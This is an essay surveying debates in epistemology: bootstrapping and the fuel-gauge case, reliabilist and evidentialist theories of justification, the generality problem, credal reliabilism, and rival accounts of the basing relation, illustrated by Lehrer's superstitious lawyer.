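A driver sees that her fuel gauge reads "half" and, because she trusts it, believes that the tank is half full. She concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this on many days, with different readings, she generalises that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*.

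Every step passes the simple reliabilist test, because Roxanne's eyes, the gauge, deduction and generalisation are all reliable. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she is justified in thinking that the gauge is accurate, although she has never compared it with anything else. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, points out that adding a no-defeater clause doesn't help, since Roxanne merely lacks evidence about the gauge, and a reliabilist can't treat that as a defeater. Generalisation isn't the problem either, because if she knew beforehand that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would be enough for her to conclude that it is accurate.

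Probabilities show what is wrong. Suppose that Roxanne initially thinks it equally likely that the gauge is accurate or faulty, and that a faulty one shows the right level one time in five. If she checks ten readings with a dipstick, an accurate gauge will agree every time, and a faulty one will do so with probability (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Ten agreements should leave her almost certain that the gauge is accurate. When she bootstraps, however, she is certain to record ten agreements even if the gauge is faulty, because she takes the level in the tank from the gauge. So

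P(accurate | ten agreements) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5,

which is what she started with.

Titelbaum calls this a *no-lose investigation*. Before it begins, Roxanne has no justification for believing the gauge is reliable. She knows the investigation can't give her justification for believing it isn't. And if she knows that reliabilism is true, she also knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. Titelbaum thinks no correct theory allows such an investigation. He compares a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he is one, and to invent convincing ones if he isn't. The jester is a ladies' man and tells the truth, but the king can't learn this from the stories, because they would have sounded the same if he weren't.

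Under Schechter's distinction, reading a gauge isn't a basic method, so Roxanne isn't justified in believing that the tank is full until she has some reason to trust the gauge. She therefore can't start using its readings to show that it is reliable. But she can still reason this way about her eyes. A hat looks blue, so she believes that it is blue and infers that her eyes are right this time. After a hundred hats, she concludes that her colour vision is reliable.

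The trouble therefore extends beyond reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argues that it affects every theory that lets a source give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. This includes evidentialist theories on which the look of the hat justifies her in believing that it is blue, whether or not she knows that such looks indicate colours. It also includes Jim Pryor's *dogmatism*, the view that experience gives people immediate but defeasible justification for beliefs about the world. Pryor seems to allow someone to reason from how things look to the conclusion that she has hands, and from there to the conclusion that she isn't a disembodied spirit deceived by a demon. Coherentists face the problem too, because, as James Van Cleve points out, they can approve the same reasoning and say that the premises and the conclusion become justified together.

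One could avoid bootstrapping by requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it. But they would have to learn of its reliability from some source, and would first need to know that this source was reliable. Van Cleve concludes that the choice is between bootstrapping and scepticism. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century philosopher of common sense, thought that people know directly that their faculties are reliable. This avoids the regress, but it seems to make knowledge of reliability even easier to get than bootstrapping does, and it comes close to using those faculties as evidence of their own reliability.

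Others try to keep privileged grounds and block only the reasoning. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to rescue reliabilism. Leite accepts that experience can justify a belief about one's hands immediately, but holds that an adult who consciously reasons from her experience must already have good grounds for thinking that no demon is deceiving her, so she can't use the reasoning to rule out the demon for the first time. Leite admits that if conscious reasoners need such grounds, immediate justification isn't enough to answer the usual sceptical arguments. One could also deny that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs. Roxanne would then be justified in believing what the gauge reads and how full the tank is, but not that the two match. That is hard to accept when she has just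 combined those two beliefs.

Bootstrapping can't convince anyone who doubts the gauge, because such a person will also doubt that the tank is full. Some philosophers think this is its only flaw. But Roxanne, in Vogel's story, doesn't doubt the gauge. She just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and she still seems to learn nothing by bootstrapping.

Using a source to test itself isn't always a mistake, so hers is more specific. If the gauge read "full" and then "empty" an hour later, with the car parked and no leak, she would have evidence against the gauge without checking the tank another way. Goldman similarly says that if eyesight went wrong at random, people would keep getting inconsistent beliefs from it and would notice. Someone who sees a blue hat, walks closer and still sees a blue hat has run a small test that her eyes could have failed. The test would miss a consistent error,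 but it can give her some reason to trust her eyes. She can begin it only if she is already justified in believing some of what she sees.

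## Can reliability and evidence be required together?

William Alston (1988), in *An Internalist Externalism*, holds that a belief is justified when it rests on an adequate ground. The ground must be a belief or experience of a kind that people can usually notice by reflecting. It is adequate if it makes the belief very probably true in the situations people typically find themselves in. The believer doesn't have to know that it does, or have any reason to think so. On this view, someone who walks up to a blue hat to check its colour can be justified in believing it is blue because of how it looks, even if she can't yet show that such looks are a good guide.

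This splits the question of whether a justified belief needs an argument into two questions. The first is whether the believer needs a ground for her belief, and the second is whether she needs a case for thinking that the ground indicates the truth. Goldman's theory requires neither, and BonJour requires both. Alston thinks she needs a ground but no case for relying on it.

Alston supports the demand for a ground with the example of someone whose correct beliefs about the stock market come to mind without any basis. Most people would deny that these beliefs are justified. He suggests that we have the concept of justification because we challenge each other's beliefs, and a person can answer a challenge only by citing something she can find out about. She needn't be able to cite her ground on every occasion. People recognise a friend by subtle features that they couldn't list, and they are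 still justified in believing who it is.

Alston then considers several ways of also requiring access to a ground's adequacy. If a person had to be justified in believing that her ground is adequate, the ground of that belief would have to meet the same requirement, and she would need an infinite hierarchy of beliefs that no human being has. One could require only that she be *able* to reach a justified belief about adequacy by reflecting. But small children can't do that, and few adults could produce good evidence that the experts they believe are trustworthy. A still weaker requirement is that she have the evidence, whether or not she could put it together. Alston doubts that he meets even this one when he believes that there is a maple near his study window, since he hasn't stored enough observations to show that sensory experience is a good guide to the physical world. He calls justified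 beliefs about adequacy "icing on the cake", good to have but not necessary for a belief to be justified.

People who challenge a belief ask what it rests on and why that indicates that the belief is true. So if the practice of challenging beliefs explains why grounds must be accessible, it also seems to favour access to their adequacy, which Alston doesn't require. He can reply that a person fully answers the question about her ground by naming it, whereas questions about adequacy could go on forever. That explains why nobody can demand a defence of adequacy for every belief, but not why nobody may demand one for beliefs based on a thermometer reading.

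Whether Paul is justified on Alston's theory depends on what his hunch is like. If he believes that it is 21 degrees because he has a feeling about the temperature, he has an accessible ground that indicates the truth, so he is justified unless something else he knows overrides that ground. If the belief simply occurs to him, he has no ground and isn't justified.

### Evidence the believer has

Juan Comesaña replaced Alston's grounds with evidence. He proposed that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process based on some evidence the believer has. According to Beddor, Comesaña thought this explained what is wrong with Norman's belief about the President, which rests on no evidence.

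But Norman could easily have some evidence. Beddor imagines that a distinctive taste or a ringing in the ears accompanies each of his clairvoyant hunches. If only real clairvoyants ever have these sensations, they are a perfect sign of where the President is. Norman then meets the requirement, but few people who thought him unjustified will change their minds. If the sensation is not evidence, then Nyrmoon, the alien whose species evolved clairvoyance, has none either, yet his beliefs were supposed to be justified.

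The requirement also has trouble with the simplest perceptual beliefs. On Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence consists of the facts she knows. If she sees a snowball in front of her, her evidence includes the fact that it is there. But Comesaña points out in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* that she can't base her belief that the snowball is there on that same fact, and that she may have no other relevant evidence. A defender of the requirement would do better to say that her evidence is her experience of the snowball.

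### One belief, many processes

Comesaña's other reason for bringing in evidence was the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilists. Each time someone forms a belief, the process they use belongs to many types, which can have different success rates. In Beddor's adaptation of an example from Conee and Feldman, a woman looks out of her window on a sunny Tuesday afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple near her house. The table gives invented success rates for some of the types her thinking belongs to.

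| Process type | True beliefs per 100 |
|---|---|
| Perception | 88 |
| Vision | 91 |
| Vision in good light | 97 |
| Telling the species of a tree by sight | 70 |
| Vision on a Tuesday afternoon | 91 |

All of these descriptions of what she did are correct. If a reliable process must be right at least 90 times in 100, she is justified under some of them and unjustified under others.

*Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Baker-Hytch, 2018) lists three conditions that Conee and Feldman set for a solution to the generality problem. It must select types by a general rule, give plausible verdicts, and not rely on notions such as strength of evidence unless it explains them in terms of success rates. Feldman had also noticed the danger of using very narrow types, which may have only one instance, or very broad ones, which lump good beliefs together with bad ones.

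Some reliabilists use ordinary language to choose the type. Martin Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For twelve of the sixteen clips, more than half of the participants used the same verb. In a follow-up study, one group's ratings of how reliable the character's way of forming the belief was correlated strongly with another group's ratings of how justified the belief was. But agreement on a verb may not be enough, because people would say "he saw it" of Goldman's walker after either a good look at the goat or a distant glimpse, though the good look justifies his belief more.

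Jack Lyons draws on cognitive science to define the relevant type as the complete information-processing algorithm behind the belief, together with the psychological variables that affect how it runs, such as how the person divides her attention. This definition separates the glimpse from the good look and ignores the day of the week. Kelly Becker's rule has a similar effect. It selects the narrowest type defined only by factors that helped to cause the belief, leaving out what the belief is about. John Greco and Mark Heller hold instead that the right type depends on the conversation in which someone calls a belief reliable. Lyons's answer looks the most promising for vision, but it is much harder to apply to someone assessing a pile of documents.

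Comesaña's solution starts from the basing relation. Suppose all of Hercule Poirot's clues point to the groundskeeper as the murderer, but he believes the groundskeeper did it because of a ouija board. Every theory has to explain what is wrong with his belief, and the obvious explanation is that he based it on the ouija board instead of the clues. Comesaña concluded that reliabilists may use the basing relation too, and that the relevant type is always *believing p on the basis of evidence e*. He adds that the believer must not have a larger body of evidence on which believing *p* would be unreliable. Suppose someone infers from Fred's grey hair that he is older than nine, but knows that he has a condition that can turn hair grey early. The hair alone then doesn't justify her belief, but her total evidence might if she also knows that Fred goes to college.

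Beddor objects that this only moves the problem from the process to the evidence, which one can describe in just as many ways. The woman's evidence could be a visual experience, a visual experience of a maple, or this particular experience of a leaf with five deep lobes. Suppose that only maples have such leaves, but she doesn't know this and would have said "maple" whatever the leaf looked like. If her evidence is the particular experience, her belief counts as reliable, though it seems unjustified.

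Alston's account of grounds suggests a reply. He compares someone who recognises a collie by its distinctive features with someone who takes any largish dog for a collie. They may have the same visual experience, but their grounds differ, because a ground includes only the features that the person's thinking responds to. On this account, the woman's ground is that she sees a leaf, which is poor evidence of a maple. But we would then need psychology to find out which features she responds to, so Comesaña's solution would end up close to Lyons's.

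Including the proposition itself in the type causes a different problem. In another of Baker-Hytch's examples, Susan believes that Shakespeare was Francis Bacon because her friend Carmen, who loves conspiracy theories, said so. If Carmen happens to be right, nobody could go wrong by *believing that Shakespeare was Bacon because Carmen says so*, since a man can't fail to be identical with himself. Baker-Hytch uses the case against a different kind of theory, but it counts equally against types that specify both the claim and the evidence.

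Baker-Hytch's main example is a historian who concludes that King Alberich freed the Mythrian slaves. The historian has excellent evidence, including a careful chronicler's report that they gained their freedom at about that time and pottery from their new home that thanks Alberich by name. But an assassin had missed the king by millimetres. If Alberich had died, the slaves would have revolted and escaped. The historian would then have found weaker evidence, such as an epitaph saying that the king had lived to free them, and would have wrongly drawn the same conclusion. The type *inferring the best explanation from chronicles and archaeology* covers both inferences, so both have the same standing. Baker-Hytch argues that a type defined by the actual chronicles and pots applies in so few possible situations that it makes little sense to call it reliable or unreliable.

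Philosophers disagree about whether Comesaña's idea can be saved. Demircioğlu (2019), in *Reliabilism, the generality problem, and the basing relation*, argues that basing is not enough to solve the generality problem, and that an adequate theory need not appeal to it. But Tolly builds a new response on Comesaña's types. Beddor draws a more modest conclusion from the Poirot example, that evidentialists have a generality problem too, because anyone who explains what is wrong with Poirot's belief must choose a description of how he formed it. That makes the problem a poor reason to prefer evidentialism, but it doesn't tell reliabilists which type to choose.

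### The trainee's diagnosis

The historian is a problem mainly for those who measure reliability by counting successes. Comesaña, like Alston, considers using conditional probability instead. Believing *p* on the basis of *e* is then reliable when

Pr(*p* | *e*) ≥ *r*,

where *r* is some suitable threshold. Evidence can make a conclusion very probable even if nobody else will ever have exactly the same evidence.

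A high conditional probability doesn't guarantee that the evidence supports the belief. Suppose 98 per cent of the trains on a line are punctual, but only 93 per cent when it snows. If *r* is 0.9, snow passes the test as a basis for believing that the train will be on time, even though snow makes delays more likely.

The kind of probability matters more. Alston meant an objective tendency, which depends on the laws of nature and not on what anyone thinks. Comesaña once explained evidential support in a similar way, but he changed his mind because of a case that Beddor calls Unknown Symptoms. In this case, a trainee doctor examines a patient whose pattern of symptoms can be caused by only one disease, so the objective probability that the patient has that disease is very high. The trainee hasn't studied the material and doesn't know about the connection. If ten diseases seem equally likely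 to him, he should be about 10 per cent confident in each, however strong the real link is.

The case is also a problem for Alston, because the trainee can see the symptoms and they do indicate the disease. Alston could answer that a trainee who just guesses isn't basing his belief on the symptoms, since he would have made the same guess whatever he saw. But imagine a trainee who, for no reason he knows of, thinks of this disease when and only when he sees these symptoms. He has an adequate ground in Alston's sense. Alston can call him unjustified only by saying that the trainee's other knowledge overrides this ground, as reliabilists say about Norman.

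A premise linking the symptoms to the disease would help the trainee, and internalists may conclude that he needs one. But he may lack training rather than an argument. An experienced consultant might recognise the disease at a glance without being able to say which signs matter, much as Peggy recognises her bird, and the consultant seems justified.

Comesaña now takes the probability to be *evidential*, meaning that it measures how confident it is rational to be. This gives the right verdict on the trainee but, as Comesaña accepts, it gives up Goldman's aim of explaining justification without epistemic terms. Philosophers who never wanted such a reduction will mind less, but they still have to say what reliability adds, since evidential probability now largely determines whether a belief is justified and nobody has explained it in terms of success rates. Evidentialists face a similar challenge.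 Beddor, in *Prospects for Evidentialism*, asks whether they can say what it is to possess evidence, and what it is for evidence to support a belief, without relying on justification.

### Reasons as inputs to reliable processes

In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor proposes two theories meant to keep both the evidence and the reduction. According to one of them, *reasons reliabilism*, an experience gives someone a reason to believe something if she has a reliable process available that tends to turn that experience into that belief. For example, the sight of the sun on the horizon gives her a reason to believe that it is setting. If a conditionally reliable process would take her from that belief to the belief that night will soon fall, she has a reason to believe that too. Her belief is justified if she bases it on such a reason and nothing ultimately defeats the reason. Defeaters are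 themselves reasons to think either that the belief is false or that her original reason doesn't indicate its truth.

Beddor uses John Pollock's rule for whether a reason is ultimately undefeated. Every reason is *in* at level 0. At each higher level, a reason is in unless a reason that was in at the previous level defeats it. A reason is ultimately undefeated if it is in at every level from some point on. The table applies the rule to Dina, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery.

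| Dina's reasons | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sculpture looks red | in | out | in | in |
| Steph says that hidden lamps make it look red | in | out | out | out |
| The curator says that Steph means another exhibition | in | in | in | in |

From level 2 onwards nothing changes, so Dina is justified in believing that the sculpture is red. Goldman's clause about alternative processes couldn't give this result. The theory also deals with the case of Harry, who could predict that Peter Unger would tell him to suspend judgement about a tree. The prediction doesn't defeat Harry's justification for believing that the tree is there, because it gives him no reason to think that there isn't a tree or that his eyes are misleading him.

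Reasons reliabilism explains the trainee case well. A trained doctor has a reliable way of getting from the symptoms to the disease, so the symptoms give her a reason to believe that the patient has it. An untrained doctor has no such process, so the symptoms give him no reason to believe this, however high the objective probability that the patient has the disease. The theory thus allows reasons to vary from person to person without appealing to evidential probability. The trainee with the strange tendency does have a reason to believe his diagnosis, but he knows that he hasn't studied, and he can reliably infer that a diagnosis that just occurs to him is probably wrong.

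Norman's case is harder. Beddor grants that Norman's clairvoyance gives him a reason for his belief, but argues that his lack of any sign of such a power defeats that reason. But a defeater must also come from a reliable process, and the conclusion that Norman isn't clairvoyant is false. If his power is stable, that conclusion is false in all nearby situations too. The inference counts as reliable only if we describe it broadly, for example as *concluding that one lacks an extraordinary power because one has never noticed a sign of it*, a process that gives nearly everyone the right answer. So the verdict on Norman depends on how we solve the generality problem.

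In the simple form that Beddor sketches, the theory also ignores how strong reasons are. Suppose that a witness who is right 99 times in 100 tells Ines that her bus has left, and another, who is right 80 times in 100, tells her that it hasn't. If both count as reliable, each gives her a reason that defeats the other's. Both reasons are out at level 1, in at level 2 and out again at level 3, so neither is ever ultimately undefeated. But if the witnesses err independently and she had no opinion beforehand, the probability that the bus has left is

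(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 0.96.

### Accurate degrees of confidence

Beddor's other theory, *credal reliabilism*, can use this figure, because it concerns *credences*, or degrees of confidence. A credence isn't true or false, but it can be closer to the truth or further from it. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, illustrates this with the Brier score, on which the accuracy of a credence *c* is

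1 − (*t* − *c*)²,

where *t* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.99, and a credence of 0.2 scores only 0.36.

Credal reliabilism has one rule for a person's starting credences and another for her later ones. Starting credences are justified if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce accurate credences. Later credences are justified if she reaches them from justified ones by a sufficiently reliable way of updating. The first rule is meant to exclude credences like those of Beddor's Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese. Ira's credences are consistent, and if he updates them in the standard way, no evidence consistent with this belief will ever change his mind.

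Evidence enters through the way a person updates their credences. To *conditionalize* is to set one's new credence in a claim to the credence one previously had in it on the supposition of everything one has since learned. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew proved that for every plan that combines starting credences with some other way of updating, there is a conditionalizing plan that is more accurate whatever the world is like. They measure a plan's accuracy by adding the accuracy of the starting credences to the accuracy of the later ones. If this makes conditionalizing the most reliable way to update, a reliabilist can explain why Dina shouldn't ignore what Steph tells her.

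Norman shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose that before his hunch he has a credence of 0.05 that the President is in New York and of 0.001 that he himself is an infallible clairvoyant. He thinks that ordinary hunches carry no information, and nothing about this hunch makes him more inclined to think he is clairvoyant. By conditionalizing he would reach a credence of

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 0.051.

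Norman is certain instead, so he isn't taking account of his total evidence. But the President is in New York, so Norman's certainty scores 1, while the careful credence would have scored about 0.10. Since his clairvoyance never fails, certainty will also outscore the careful credence on his other hunches.

This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that *some* conditionalizing plan beats Norman's. That plan may begin with different credences, such as those of someone who trusted his hunches from the start. Beddor concedes that the argument for conditionalizing fails if only the accuracy of the resulting credences matters, though conditionalizing might still be the most reliable method in normal cases. He also suggests that people must use the most reliable process available to them, which for Norman seems to be trusting his hunches. A credal reliabilist can count Norman as unjustified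 only by judging his way of updating by how well it works for people in general, and this again requires a broad description of the process.

The trainee's problem recurs with his starting credences. He could reach the right diagnosis by conditionalizing if he began with a high credence in the disease given the symptoms. That credence would be accurate wherever human biology is the same, even if he had it by luck. Accuracy across similar situations therefore can't be enough for justification, and the theory also needs a condition on how he came by the credence. Beddor's rule includes such a condition, which a guess would not meet. Reasons reliabilism explains the difference between the trainee and the trained doctor more naturally than the other theory does, but it needs some way of weighing reasons.

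### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa thinks the two sides describe different achievements. In *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, he calls a belief *apt* if it comes from an intellectual virtue, a competence that, in the right conditions, would mostly lead to the truth on a certain range of questions. He calls it *justified* only if it fits coherently into the believer's perspective, perhaps because she has other beliefs that give adequate reasons for it. *Animal knowledge* requires only an apt belief, while *reflective knowledge* requires one that is also justified in this sense.

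An infant may respond to nearby food almost as a thermometer responds to heat, and can have animal knowledge that the food is there. An adult who knows something about food and about her own senses can have reflective knowledge that it is there. Her wider understanding will probably also make her more reliable.

Coherence among beliefs isn't enough, however. Sosa imagines a demon's victim whose beliefs fit together and include an account of why his faculties are trustworthy. He believes there is a black cube of coal in front of him, but his visual experience is of a round white snowball. Something is wrong with him even if we consider only his own mind, and another belief about his reliability wouldn't fix it, because his beliefs need to respond to his experience.

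The distinction helps explain why people have divided reactions to the familiar cases. Norman's belief may be apt, but he has no view of himself that makes sense of it. Renée, the demon's victim who seems to herself to be drinking coffee, does have a coherent perspective. Sosa adds that aptness is relative to an environment, so Renée's perceptual beliefs are apt relative to our environment but not to hers.

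Sosa's solution is partly a division of terms, with "apt" going to reliabilists and "justified" to internalists, but he also makes claims that one side rejects. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature in any sense that matters, so Sosa must either grant Truetemp animal knowledge or explain why the implant doesn't give him a virtue. The perspective required for reflective knowledge also consists of beliefs. If the believer needed reflective knowledge of each of these, Alston's infinite hierarchy would return. If they only need to be apt and fit together, even reflective knowledge depends on beliefs that she may be unable to defend without arguing in a circle.

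Norman also can't use the distinction to decide what to believe. When it occurs to him that the President is in New York, he can accept the thought or suspend judgement, but he can't accept it as an animal and suspend judgement as a reflective person. BonJour thinks he should suspend judgement. A reliabilist who disagrees has to show that aptness is what should matter to Norman when he makes up his mind, even though he can't tell whether his belief is apt.

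## Must the argument be what produced the belief?

Suppose that an hour after his clairvoyant thought, Norman turns on the television and sees the President giving a live speech in New York. He now has an excellent argument for something he already believes. The broadcast didn't produce his belief and can't justify it retroactively. Whether it justifies his belief now seems to depend on whether he comes to rely on it or hardly notices it because he was already certain.

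An argument that someone gives after forming a belief can do at least three things. It can *reveal* the ground on which she held the belief all along, as when Ines mentions the thermometer because someone asks why she thinks it is 21 degrees. It can *replace* the old ground or add to it, as when Norman comes to rely on the broadcast. Or it can merely make the belief *look supported*, while she would go on believing exactly as before if the argument failed. She might use the same words in each case, so we need an account of basing to tell the cases apart.

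### Causal theories

On a *causal theory*, a person bases a belief on a reason, meaning whatever the belief rests on, when the reason causes the belief in an appropriate way. Some versions consider only what first produced the belief. They can explain why people are justified in believing that tigers are native to Asia although hardly anyone remembers learning it. But people can gain new bases for a belief and lose old ones, as the survey *Epistemic Reasons II* points out. Most causal theorists therefore look at what *sustains* the belief now. On this view, if the broadcast helps to sustain Norman's belief, he bases the belief on it.

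The standard difficulty is that a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way, through a *deviant causal chain*. In Alvin Plantinga's example, he suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for believing that. In a case adapted from John Turri, a malfunction in Wilt's brain causes his belief that the lettuce has wilted to sustain his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games this season.

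Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes. This excludes the case of Sylvia, because the accident with the tea comes between seeing her and the belief about the leg. However, many good arguments have several steps. If Sally infers *q* from *p* and then *t* from *q*, McCain has to say that her belief in *t* isn't based on *p*, though he adds that it still depends on *p*. Titus and Carter also object, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, that a reason can directly cause a belief in someone who has no idea that the reason bears on it.

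On Turri's view, the way a reason causes a belief must manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of taking experience at face value. A freak malfunction manifests no such trait. But a pessimist might think "yet so much food is bad" whenever he thinks that some food is good. This is a settled habit, but he doesn't treat the good food as evidence about the rest.

Ru Ye adds that the reason must cause the belief *because* the person believes that it supports the belief. The pessimist has no such belief. Ye's account also allows someone to form a belief first and base it on a reason later. Ram Neta describes a case that is harder for the account. Roderick, who is dying, thinks that the only worthwhile thing he ever did was to solve a famous problem in epistemology. Timothy then proves to him that the solution fails. Roderick believes that this failure supports the conclusion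 that his life was worthless. He falls into despair, and the despair leads him to believe the conclusion without inferring it. Yet his belief about what the failure supports presumably helped cause the despair, so Ye's definition seems to count the failure as his basis for believing that his life was worthless.

### Counterfactual, doxastic and mixed theories

Marshall Swain's *counterfactual theory* also allows a belief to be based on some reasons that did not cause it. Suppose a timer switches on a lamp at seven, and the owner would have switched it on if the timer had failed. Swain holds that a person bases a belief on a reason if the reason causes the belief or, like the owner, would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent. In imagining that situation, we keep the reason and the belief, and change as little as possible in what else she believes and has evidence for.

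Joseph Tolliver's pendulum case is the best-known objection. A student measures a pendulum and finds that it is one metre long. She knows that length *L* and period *T* (the time of a full swing) are related by

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*),

where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared, so she calculates a period of about two seconds. She also knows that one can work out the length from the period. If the measurement hadn't caused her belief about the length, but she had still held both beliefs, then according to Tolliver her belief about the period would have caused the one about the length. Swain's theory therefore implies that she bases the length on the period, which is backwards. A defender could forbid extra inferences when imagining what would have happened, since the student would have to make a new calculation to get from the period to the length.

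*Doxastic theories* make basing depend on what the believer thinks of her reasons. In the simplest version, she bases a belief on a reason if she believes it is a good reason for that belief. Tolliver adds a condition meant to get the direction of basing right in the pendulum case. Like inferential internalism, these theories seem to exclude small children, and they leave out reasons a person is unaware of. They can also count a belief as based on a reason when it isn't. Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him, and the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Accepting this doesn't make him base his belief about what he had for breakfast on his belief in God.

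*Mixed theories* combine the two ideas. Robert Audi and Helen Longino require both a suitable cause and a belief that the reason is good, so their theories face the difficulties of both. Keith Korcz thinks either can be enough. A reason that causes the belief is a basis unless the person has rejected it. Believing that a reason is good can also make it a basis, provided the person believes this because of the reason and the belief it supports. Ezekiel fails this test because he takes his leader's word that the reason is good. Critics find the theory ad hoc because it joins two unlike conditions with an "or". Korcz answers that people take account of evidence in two ways, by being moved by it and by judging it, and that a theory that ignored conscious judgement would be odd.

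### The superstitious lawyer

Keith Lehrer devised the case that divides these theories. Someone has committed eight murders. The available evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven of them, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth too. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves his client's innocence of that murder. He understands the proof and accepts that it is conclusive. But the crimes are so horrible that he, like everyone else, badly wants to believe that one person committed them all, and the proof alone could never overcome that wish. Only his faith in the cards causes and sustains his belief.

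Lehrer thinks the proof gives the lawyer knowledge. If he is right, and if knowledge requires basing a belief on a good reason, then a person can base a belief on a reason that has no causal influence on it.

| Theory | Does he base his belief on the proof? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | Only the cards produce and sustain the belief |
| Counterfactual (Swain) | Yes | The proof would have caused the belief if the cards had not |
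| Doxastic (Tolliver) | Yes | He believes that the proof is a good reason |
| Mixed, requiring both (Audi, Longino) | No | The proof causes nothing |
| Mixed, requiring either (Korcz) | Yes | He judges the proof to be good because he has studied it |

Swain asks what would have happened if the lawyer had lacked the cards and *still* believed in his client's innocence. In that situation, the lawyer's wish can't have been strong enough to prevent the belief, so nothing would have stopped the proof from causing it. Swain's verdict looks wrong at first because without the cards the lawyer would have gone on thinking his client guilty, but Swain's question assumes that the lawyer still believes in his innocence.

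Goldman was unconvinced by the example. When he clearly imagined the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, it seemed wrong to him to call the belief justified. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997) reports that Audi argued for the same verdict. If the cards had indicated that the client was guilty, the lawyer would have believed it, and if they had indicated that the client's wife was guilty, he would have believed that too, so he is right only by luck.

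Korcz replies that these complaints are about the cards. If the cards never err and the lawyer knows this, he can be justified, and the proof makes him even more so. But this change weakens the example. The cards now give the lawyer a good reason for his belief, so the fact that he seems justified is no longer a sign that he bases it on the proof.

Bondy and Carter offer another defense of Lehrer's view of basing in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*. They argue that the lawyer infers his client's innocence from the evidence, and that inferring a conclusion from premises one believes is enough for basing. On their account, a person makes such an inference when she believes that her own belief in the premises is a good reason for her own belief in the conclusion. They add "her own" because of Roderick, who thinks that his failure supports the claim that his life was worthless, but doesn't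 regard his belief that he failed as his reason for believing that claim.

Bondy and Carter offer a simpler story than Lehrer's, without its distractions. A lawyer works for a group of brain scientists, who have made it impossible for any evidence about her client's guilt or innocence to affect what she believes. She reasons carefully, sees that the evidence shows her client is innocent, and believes that he is. She would let the evidence influence her if she could. Bondy and Carter think she has plainly drawn an inference, so her belief is justified. They don't insist that such a lawyer knows her client is innocent. Lehrer's lawyer could easily have drawn a different card and been wrong, and many philosophers think this rules out knowledge.

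The account also covers people who reason less well than the brain scientists' victim, who does everything a good reasoner can do. A juror, for example, might decide that the defendant is guilty as soon as she sees his tattoos. Later she hears conclusive DNA evidence and sincerely regards it as an excellent reason for her belief, but she would remain certain even if the laboratory withdrew the result. By Bondy and Carter's test, she bases her belief on the DNA evidence because she believes that it is a good reason to hold that belief. It is more natural to say that the evidence only makes her belief look supported. Bondy and Carter could answer that she does base her belief on the evidence, but badly. Their test would still not distinguish an argument that someone relies on from one that she merely approves of.

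### Committing oneself to a reason

The juror is not ready to give up her belief if the DNA evidence fails. *On Justifying and Being Justified* (Leite 2004) makes such readiness central to an account of basing. Most theories treat a person's grounds as settled before anyone asks about them, so that when she states her reasons she is giving a report, which may be mistaken. Leite argues that often she is not giving a report, because someone who is asked why she believes a claim usually thinks about the claim and not about her own psychology. If she answered, "To the best of my knowledge, my reasons are these", people would tell her to make up her mind.

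Leite compares stating one's reasons to declaring an intention. When a woman sincerely says "I intend to leave on Friday", she normally settles what she intends by saying it. When she sincerely says that she believes a suspect is innocent because of a witness's testimony, she likewise makes the testimony her reason, and commits herself to giving up the belief or finding better support if the testimony proves worthless. So successfully justifying a belief is more like checkmating an opponent than like reporting that one has won. On this view, mature people are justified when they can defend their beliefs in this way with reasons that are in fact good, and don't already hold them on bad grounds.

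A person can take on a commitment without putting it into words. If you see footprints in a snowy meadow and remark that someone has been there, the footprints are your reason even though you haven't deliberated. An inarticulate mechanic can defend his diagnosis by tapping the fuel pump and saying "Listen to that". Leite also thinks that many beliefs have no particular basis until someone defends them. Countless experiences explain why he believes that he lives in the United States, but he doesn't now base the belief on any specific reasons.

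One of Leite's objections to the usual picture is that it allows a person to say, "My belief rests on this reason, but I don't base it on this reason, because it is a bad one." He finds this incoherent. Yet people do say very similar things. A man might tell his therapist that he still believes he is stupid only because his father used to say so, and that this is a terrible reason. Leite can reply that the man's rationality has broken down here, and that the father's remarks explain his belief without being his reason for it. But then a discreditable source that the man has disowned still sustains his belief, and that surely matters to whether he is justified.

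Leite makes a similar exception for people who rationalise. They may sincerely offer reasons, and even use them in private thought, but those reasons don't become grounds for their belief because they don't explain why they hold it. This exception gives the right result for the juror. It also seems to exclude Lehrer's lawyer, since the proof plays no part in explaining his belief. But in making it, Leite concedes much of the causal theorist's position, because whether a declaration has given someone a new ground depends partly on what sustains her belief, and she may be wrong about that.

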